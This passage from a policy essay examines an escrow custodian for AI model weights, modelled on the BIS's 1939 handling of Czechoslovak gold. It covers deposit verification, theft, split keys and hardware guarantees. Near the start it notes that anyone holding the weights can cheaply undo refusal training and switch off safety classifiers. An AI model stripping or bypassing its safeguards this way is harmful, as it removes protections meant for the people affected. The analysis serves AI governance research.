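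A state that received only the weights would therefore get something closer to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but Patell and Guest point out that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo this training. An escrow agreement could require the developer to deposit the classifiers too, but a state with the weights on its own computers could switch the classifiers off.

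The custodian would also have to show that it had the right model. A gold depositor can have bars weighed and tested, and in March 1939 the records in London and Prague showed the same amount to within rounding. The custodian can check a file for changes just as precisely by computing a short fingerprint from it, which will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single number. It can also prove from time to time that it still has the whole file, without showing the file to anyone.

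But a fingerprint does not prove what the file contains. A developer could deposit an older model or a file of random numbers, and the custodian could preserve it for years. To rule this out, someone has to run the deposited model and compare it with the one the developer is selling. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to check that the weights under test match those in public use. The check would take place in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, which is the kind of opponent a custodian would worry about.

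The test would have to take place before the developer or custodian encrypted the deposit, or with the key available. Otherwise a beneficiary might not learn that its deposit was worthless until it needed it. But Hurel and colleagues list model theft, manipulation of the model and stolen login details among the risks of letting outside evaluators examine advanced models. They were writing about evaluators, but a custodian would have everything an evaluator with the deepest access could see, and would have it for much longer.

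### Gold and weights compared

| | Gold | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A bar can be in only one place | Every copy is complete |
| Release to the wrong party | The recipient can return the metal or an equal weight | Nobody can be sure that every copy has gone |
| Ageing | The metal does not deteriorate | Newer models overtake it within months |
| Proof of deposit | Weighing and testing the metal | A fingerprint and a test of the running model |
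| Use | The owner can sell it as it is | The user needs chips, electricity and engineers |
| Upkeep | A secure vault | A secure computer and new versions from the developer |
| Danger | It can pay for weapons | It can help carry out an attack |

When the Reichsbank obtained the 1,845 bars in London, the National Bank lost them. Weights can be copied, so if a foreign government stole a copy from a custodian, the beneficiaries could still use the weights and might never learn of the theft. To deprive the beneficiaries, the government would have to stop the custodian from releasing the weights.

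A custodian could make the weights harder to block by keeping complete copies in several countries, because a government could then block one site without blocking the others. The National Bank could only divide its gold between cities, whereas each site would hold all of the weights. But a thief would need to break into only the least secure site. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and that resisting a determined state would require the fourth or fifth.

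Because weights can be copied, returning them also wouldn't undo a wrongful transfer. The Allies could replace Czechoslovakia's melted-down bars with other gold, even decades later, but a government that wrongly received model weights could return the file and keep a copy. Publication would be worse, because developers lose control of weights once they are public (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A court could order compensation, but it could not make the weights secret again.

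The beneficiary may also lack the computing power to use the weights. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, leaving about 5 per cent for everyone else. A stronger power could let the custodian release the weights and then refuse to sell the beneficiary the chips to run them. Belfield himself proposes denying advanced chips to countries that do not adopt approved safety rules.

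The custodian could avoid this problem by running the model on its own chips and giving the beneficiaries access over the internet. The weights would never leave its data centre, which Scher and Thiergart consider a promising basis for monitoring how people use a model. The custodian could also correct mistakes more easily, by cutting off a user who turned out to have no right to the model. But the beneficiaries would again depend on remote access, this time to the custodian's computers, which would be in some country's territory. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting.

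### A deposit that nobody updates

Suppose a developer deposits a model as good as the best closed model on the market and never updates it. A year later, the developer's government cuts off a foreign state's access, and the custodian immediately releases the weights to that state. The value of the state's right to the weights depends on what models it could have downloaded for free.

It would have model weights to download, since Stauffacher notes that China publishes those of several of its leading models. How far open models trail the best closed ones can vary by task and over time, so the example uses an assumed lag of three, six or twelve months.

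If open models stay *L* months behind the best closed ones, the deposited model's lead over them after *t* months is *L* − *t*:

| Assumed gap (*L*) | Deposit against the best open model after 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Level | 9 months behind |
| 6 months | 3 months ahead | 6 months behind |
| 12 months | 9 months ahead | Level |

If open models trailed by three or six months, the state would do better after a year to download a newer one than to use the deposited weights. The right would still be worth something after a year only if open models trailed by more than twelve months.

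A deposited model might be worth keeping even after open models overtake it, if a state has built its software around it. The estimate also assumes the gap stays the same, but companies publish open models by choice and could stop. If they all stopped on the day of the deposit, the deposited model would keep its initial lead over the best open model indefinitely. A release right is therefore partly insurance against the end of open publication.

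Regular updates would preserve much more of the deposit's value. With a new deposit every month, the state would never be much more than a month behind the best closed model. If open models trailed by three months, the state would stay about two months ahead of the best of them. But each update would need the developer's cooperation and its government's permission, whereas Czechoslovakia's gold in London needed nothing more from anyone to keep its value. A government that wanted to weaken the right could forbid the next update without seizing anything or pressuring the custodian. Immunity like the BIS's would not prevent this, because it protects only what a custodian already holds.

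An up-to-date deposit would have lost little of its value during the nineteen days of June 2026. But it would have been useful only to a state that already had enough chips and could get the weights released and running within days.

### Two opposite ways to fail

A custodian can release an asset to the wrong party, as the BIS did in March 1939, or withhold it from the right one, as the Allied gold commission did from 1958 to 1982. Precautions against one failure can make the other more likely. If four governments must all approve a release, an impostor will struggle to get the weights, but any one of the four can keep them from a state that is entitled to them.

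A custodian of gold who is in doubt should usually wait for a court, because a few months' delay does the rightful owner little harm. The right to a set of weights, however, may be valuable for only a few months. If the best open models trail the deposited weights by three months, a three-month court case would use up that entire lead. A stronger power could therefore get what it wanted by raising a plausible doubt and prolonging the case, even if it eventually lost.

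Releasing the weights too readily could do greater and more lasting harm, including to people in countries outside the agreement. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. If soldiers overthrew a beneficiary's government and sent a correctly signed request, a custodian that obeyed such requests might give them a model like this, and they could copy it before any court met.

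The harm from wrongly releasing weights, or wrongly refusing to release them, depends on how old the model is. Once open models have caught up, either mistake does little harm, because anyone can download a model about as capable. The custodian's most important decisions would come in the first few months after each deposit, when the weights are most dangerous in the wrong hands and most valuable to the states that were promised them.

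## Would a central-bank-style trustee stay neutral toward the beneficiaries of AI weights?

A custodian of AI weights modelled on the BIS would have rival states on its board, treaty immunity and a data centre in another country. No such institution exists, so any claim about how it would treat its beneficiaries is an inference from how the BIS and its sub-custodians handled gold. The custodian could fail a beneficiary in two opposite ways, which are easier to compare with an invented scenario for each.

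### March 1939 with weights instead of gold

In the first scenario, which is invented, a custodian holds the weights of a recent AI model for a small state called Alda. Two of Alda's officials can have a full copy sent out by signing an order with their registered digital keys. The custodian has a banker's mandate, as the BIS did. Its board includes a director from Alda's larger neighbour, Boria, which helped found the custodian but has no right to a copy because it refuses safety inspections. The weights are stored in a third country, Corland, whose government has promised the custodian immunity.

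Boria then occupies Alda. The days in the table count from the invasion:

| Day | History: 1939 | Invented: the same steps with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | German troops occupy Prague | Borian troops occupy Alda's capital |
| 3 | Two directors sign an order in favour of the Reichsbank | Two officials sign an order to send Alda's copy to Boria's defence ministry |
| 6 | The BIS instructs London, and the gold moves between two BIS accounts | The custodian checks the signatures and instructs Corland, which sends the file |
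| 7 | Norman reports that he has refused the French proposals | A director asks for a delay, but Boria already has the model |
| 8–9 | The Reichsbank swaps 17 tonnes for gold on the Continent | Boria makes more copies |
| 17 | The first bars leave Amsterdam for Berlin | Borian engineers are adapting the model for military use |

Nobody at the custodian or in Corland broke a rule. The order was genuine, Corland respected the immunity, and the Borian director did not have to do anything.

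The main difference is speed. In 1939 all the gold was still in London a week after the invasion, so Beyen and Norman had several chances to stop the transfer. If Alda's file is two terabytes and the line carries ten gigabits a second, copying it takes about 27 minutes, so any safeguard would have to work before the custodian sent its instruction to Corland.

Boria would always gain by taking more gold, but it would gain little by stealing a model it already had. This difference could also help Alda, because Boria would have much less reason to force Alda's officials to sign if the treaty gave Boria a copy too. However, that would mean letting a state that refuses inspections have the model.

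### When the host country says no

In the second scenario, also invented, Alda is at peace. The developer's government cuts off Alda's access to the model, which entitles Alda to a copy under the treaty. The custodian approves the release. But the developer's government pressures Corland, which writes to the company running the data centre, telling it not to carry out the custodian's orders without permission. The company complies, so Alda doesn't get the model, even though Corland has seized nothing.

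The British Treasury sent the Bank of England a very similar letter in September 1939, with no deadline, and Norman obeyed it despite his objections. According to the Bank of England, he also ruled that the Treasury should get copies of all non-routine correspondence with the BIS. The Bank, as sub-custodian, was therefore reporting on its customer to the British government. A data centre company could do the same, and Corland would then know which states were asking for weights before they received them.

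A host can also bargain with what it has blocked. According to the Auckland Star's *Czech Gold* (1939), Captain Crookshank, a British minister, told the Commons on 22 May that the government would not release the Czech assets it had frozen until somebody took on Czechoslovakia's obligations. Corland might similarly demand a trade concession from Alda, or pass on a demand from the developer's government.

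Yet Corland's refusal would have saved Alda in the first scenario. In March 1939 Britain respected the BIS's immunity, and Germany got the gold. In September Britain overrode that immunity to keep gold from Germany. Making the host stronger or weaker would therefore only replace one danger with the other. The treaty has to distinguish between orders that the host or custodian should stop and orders they must carry out.

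### The case for a custodian like the BIS

Treaty immunity would be worth having in the second scenario. On 20 June 1939 Simon told the Commons he had been advised that the BIS's immunities could end only if all the governments party to the treaty agreed (Hansard). He called the transfer "a very deplorable event", and one MP asked him to consider denouncing the treaty, but he kept to it. Alda would want a host that honours a treaty even when doing so is embarrassing. But the British government stopped honouring the treaty within days of going to war that September, and a government that saw the release of a powerful model as a security threat might do the same.

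During the war, the BIS also had directors from countries that were fighting each other, and it put necessary decisions to them by correspondence. The German and Italian central banks wanted to keep it as a place to talk after the war. So did some British officials, and a Treasury letter of June 1944 argued that leaving the BIS would immediately harm the war effort. States may be slower to attack a custodian that both sides expect to need.

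Its reputation gives it another reason to behave well, because central banks can take their deposits elsewhere. When MPs attacked the transfer, Sir Herbert Williams asked whether foreigners would withdraw their money in a panic if the Bank of England refused to cash cheques. With weights, the developer would have more leverage than Alda, because it could withhold the next update if the custodian leaked a model, while Alda could not easily move its right to another custodian. Concern for reputation would therefore probably protect the developer's secrets better than it would protect Alda's access.

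Finally, the BIS has sometimes refused. It kept Baltic gold from the Soviet Union, blocked the dividends of several occupied countries and suspended Russia in 2022. It also did business with a central bank in exile. Its list of wartime gold purchases includes 351 kilograms from "Bank Polski (London)", bought while Poland was occupied. The amount was small, but the BIS evidently accepted that managers who had escaped could still sell their bank's gold. In the first scenario, Alda would need the custodian to take the same view.

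### The case against

In a newspaper interview from Basel on 31 May 1939, headlined *Czech Gold*, Beyen called the transfer purely technical and regretted that it had become a political issue. A manager who thought the same way would send Alda's weights to Boria as soon as the signatures were verified, and the BIS's present statutes would not require otherwise.

A custodian of weights would also depend more on its host than the BIS did, because a data centre needs electricity, network connections and repairs, while gold can lie in a vault for years. Corland could interrupt any of these services and call it a technical fault.

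The BIS's rules on the independence of its directors worked unevenly. The statutes barred government officials and ministers from the board unless they were governors of central banks, and Funk was both a minister and the head of the Reichsbank. Simon regretted the exception but told MPs that the government could not ask the British directors to answer to it. So the British government stayed out of the BIS's decisions while Germany had a minister on the board. The same rule for a custodian of weights would restrain only the governments that chose to respect it.

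The BIS never found a good way to keep warring members out of its decisions. In January 1941 somebody suggested a committee of the president and two neutral directors. The British directors and the Treasury approved, but nothing happened. Axis members of the management revived the idea in early 1942, and the BIS dropped it again.

A custodian's concern for its own survival may be the hardest of these problems to fix. According to the Bank of England, the British directors were so anxious for the BIS to survive that they wanted it to take on as little new business as possible. In 1941 they opposed its president, Thomas McKittrick, travelling to America, because people might think that men from Berlin and Vichy were running the bank while he was away, and the BIS might be blacklisted. Doing little was a fairly safe policy for gold, which keeps its value in a vault. A custodian of weights that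 tried to avoid attention in a crisis would postpone updates and releases until Alda's right was worth very little.

The case against is stronger. The BIS's advantages mainly protect a depositor from outsiders, such as creditors or a hostile parliament. In the two scenarios, the threats to Alda come from whoever controls its officials and whoever controls the building. An exact copy of the BIS would probably treat its members alike and still fail Alda in both. But the founders of a new custodian could write different rules and test them against the events of 1939.

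### Which rules would have stopped the order?

A trustee with a duty to the beneficiary would have had good reason, in Beyen's place, to go to court before instructing London on 21 March. But this duty would not help Alda if Corland blocked the data centre, because the trustee would no longer control the asset, as with the Young Loan. It also risks paternalism, because a trustee might decide that Alda was better off without a dangerous model. The treaty could limit this risk by requiring the trustee to preserve Alda's access and to refuse only orders that would hand that access to somebody else.

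**Suspension after occupation.** Britain's Act of March 1939 is a useful model because new managers could not undo the freeze, and its main restriction lasted until the Treasury lifted it (UK Parliament). A similar rule in the BIS's statutes would have stopped the order of 18 March without anyone having to prove duress. But somebody has to decide when the rule applies. Boria could back a rival government after an election in Alda and get Alda's rights suspended without sending troops. Suspensions should therefore lapse unless the custodian renews them, perhaps every 30 days. Alda could also name officials abroad to act for it during an occupation, though they might use that power against a lawful government at home.

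**A waiting period.** The BIS acted on 21 March, three days after the National Bank signed. The table shows what different delays would have allowed. Its last column is an inference about weights, and assumes that open models are three months behind the deposited one:

| Delay from 21 March | Release date | What had happened by then | Share of the model's lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 24 March | The French government had approached London | 3% |
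| 7 days | 28 March | Britain's freeze had become law, but did not cover the BIS's gold | 8% |
| 14 days | 4 April | The BIS board had met | 15% |
| 166 days | 3 September | Britain had declared war on Germany | All |

A two-week delay looks like the best compromise. The board could have considered the order in that time, and Alda would keep most of the model's lead. But the board might have approved the release anyway, so a delay helps only if someone uses the time.

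A country that expects an invasion also needs to act quickly. The waiting period should therefore apply to orders that send weights to a new recipient, but not to orders that move Alda's stored copy to a safer country. Several central banks made a similar move when they had the BIS ship their gold to New York.

The custodian would also have to tell its members about the order so that they could object. On 20 June 1939 the MP Arthur Henderson asked Simon to ensure that the British directors reported any future proposal to give a victim's assets to its aggressor (Hansard). In March the French had apparently learned of the transfer because Auboin contacted Fournier. A duty to notify every member would have been more reliable. But in the second scenario, the developer's government would then also learn that Alda was asking for the weights, in time to put pressure on Corland.

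Each of Alda's officials could have a second key that served as a duress signal, producing a normal receipt while secretly freezing the account. This might have helped Peroutka and Malík, who had to sign while a German commissioner controlled their bank. Central bankers in the region did hide things from German officials. Michálek suggests that Slovakia's wartime central bank may have spread gold movements over several accounts to disguise its reserves.

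However, a signal is useless if the custodian can ignore it. If Prague's warning had reached Basel by 18 March, as Ash reports, the BIS already had its duress signal and transferred the gold anyway. The freeze would therefore have to be automatic, but that would let a single frightened or disloyal official cut Alda off. Boria might also learn about the second keys and threaten the officials until they gave up the right ones. The custodian could require officials to confirm an order in person in a neutral country, but their families might still be in Alda.

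An independent panel could have examined the order before Beyen sent it to London. Its decision would need to bind the custodian, since the Bank of England carried out another BIS order on 1 June 1939 without waiting for the legal opinion that Simon had said he wanted. The panel should also decide by majority. When the MP Geoffrey Mander suggested a conference of the BIS's founding states, Simon doubted that they would all agree.

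The treaty would also have to say what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If the custodian then keeps the weights, a stronger power can win by delaying the case, but if it releases them, so can Boria. One compromise would be to release them only to a recipient that Alda had registered in peacetime, though Boria might have captured the registered data centre by then.

Storing the gold in several countries would not have changed the March transfer, because the BIS could have ordered every vault to release it. It would have helped against the British stop order in September, and storing the weights this way would help Alda if Corland alone refused. It may also be wise to spread out the custodian's offices, since an invasion could threaten them. The BIS left Basel from May to October 1940 and worked from a hotel in Château-d'Oex, further inside Switzerland, because the Swiss planned to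 evacuate the border regions if fighting began.

Each extra copy gives thieves another place to steal the weights. The custodian could reduce that risk by encrypting every copy and keeping the key elsewhere, but whoever held the key would have the power Beyen had in 1939.

### Dividing the key among seven holders

A split key avoids giving that power to one person. The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and four determine a cubic curve, whose equation contains *x*³. The custodian hides the key in a cubic curve and gives each holder one point on it. Any four holders can work out the curve and find the key.

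Suppose the key is 5. The custodian chooses three other numbers at random, say 3, 2 and 1, and uses them to write the curve

*f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x* + 2*x*² + *x*³

The key is the value of the curve when *x* is 0. The seven holders receive its values at 1 to 7:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 11 | 27 | 59 | 113 | 195 | 311 | 467 |

Holders 1 to 4 can recover the key with this formula, which works for any cubic curve:

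*f*(0) = 4 × 11 − 6 × 27 + 4 × 59 − 113 = 5

Holders 4 to 7 multiply their shares by 35, −84, 70 and −20 instead, and also get 5. Each of the 35 possible groups of four has its own multipliers. If only holders 1, 2 and 3 cooperate, they can work out that the key is 118 minus the fourth holder's share, but this is no use to them because they do not know that share. Real systems use an enormous number as the key, and a form of arithmetic that prevents anyone from inferring anything about it from the size of the shares.

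If four of seven holders must approve a release, any four can block it by refusing, because only three are left to approve. In general, if *k* of the seven must approve, 8 − *k* can block.

The effect on the 1939 transfer depends on who the holders would have been. Suppose they were the seven states that signed the convention setting up the BIS, and that Germany, Italy and Japan all approved:

| Approvals needed | Refusals needed to block | What Germany would still have needed |
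|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Nothing |
| 4 | 4 | One of Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland |
| 5 | 3 | Two of them |
| 6 | 2 | Three of them |
| 7 | 1 | All four |

If the transfer had needed four approvals, France could not have stopped it alone. Norman might have approved the order as routine, by the same reasoning that led him to refuse the French proposals, and that would have been enough for it to go through. A split key would have turned one decision into seven, but it would have protected Czechoslovakia only if the holders had believed they had a duty to ask about duress.

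Requiring six of the seven approvals would have made the gold safer, since France would have needed only one ally to block the transfer. But in the second scenario, the developer's government would also need only one ally to keep Alda from its weights. If all seven had to approve, that government could do this alone, as the United States did with the Czechoslovak gold.

In a war, some holders may also be unreachable, which has the same effect as a refusal. The BIS lost direct contact with many of its members during the Second World War. If Alda and Boria each held a share, Boria would have two of the four it needed as soon as it occupied Alda. The other holders could make the captured share useless by agreeing on new shares and destroying their old ones. The split key also protects the weights only until the first full release, because the recipient can then copy the unencrypted file without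 anyone's permission.

### Rules built into the chips

The custodian could prevent that by running the model for Alda on chips that blocked export of the weights. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with an added "guarantee processor", which can prove what the chip has done and limit what it will do. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect it. The paper does not propose this for weight escrow, but the same technology could make a chip check for four approvals before it decrypted Alda's model.

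It is hard to build a chip that rival countries would all trust, because a country could hide a weakness in the design. People have long suspected that the US National Security Agency did this in two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly change the rules on its own, and other countries could trust the device as long as they did not think the blocs were working together.

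This solution makes an unauthorised release harder but gives each bloc something close to a veto. If disagreement locks the device, a bloc that makes one of the processors may be able to shut Alda out by building in a fault.

Inspection would not catch every compromised chip either. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors tested one finished device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of a thousand compromised devices. That is useful against a state that needs many chips to train a secret model. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model may require only one compromised device, which the same test would have a 0.1 per cent chance of catching. They propose other checks, including constantly supervising the factories and sending each buyer a random selection of devices.

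Even a chip that worked perfectly would have transferred Czechoslovakia's gold if its rule had been to execute any order with two valid signatures. It would have done so faster than Beyen did, and colleagues could not have asked for a delay. To prevent the transfer, the rule would have needed an exception for orders given under occupation, and a chip cannot detect an occupation by itself.

Patell and Guest describe the same problem with "active shields", weapons designed to fire only after an attack. Keeping a weapon within a certain area only requires detecting its location, but ensuring that it never strikes first requires determining who started a war. Each side also has a reason to argue for tests it secretly knows how to fool. Boria, for example, might want the chip to accept a declaration from Alda's president that Borian troops had come by invitation. Germany obtained something similar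 in the early hours of 15 March 1939, when the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed a declaration placing his people's fate in Hitler's hands.

For a custodian of weights, the questions might divide like this:

| A chip could check | People would have to judge |
|---|---|
| Whether the signatures match the registered keys | Whether the officials signed freely |
| Whether enough holders have approved | Whether Alda is under occupation |
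| Whether the waiting period has ended | Which of two governments represents Alda |
| Whether the model is running on an approved chip | Whether the developer's government has broken its promise of access |

People can disagree in good faith about the second column. In November 2018, Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela was trying to get about 14 tonnes of gold back from the Bank of England. According to Ash, Reuters reported that Venezuela feared losing the gold to sanctions, while *The Times* reported concerns that Maduro would sell it for personal gain. Both fears could have been justified, and checking the signatures on Venezuela's request would not have shown which mattered more.

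The key holders could judge such disputes themselves, but they would usually be governments or central banks with interests of their own. An independent panel would be a better judge of questions of fact, and the chips should be set to require its signature as well as the holders'. Its members should come from countries that neither supply the model nor store it. The states would have to appoint them before a crisis, because once Alda was occupied, Boria would have a say in any new appointments.
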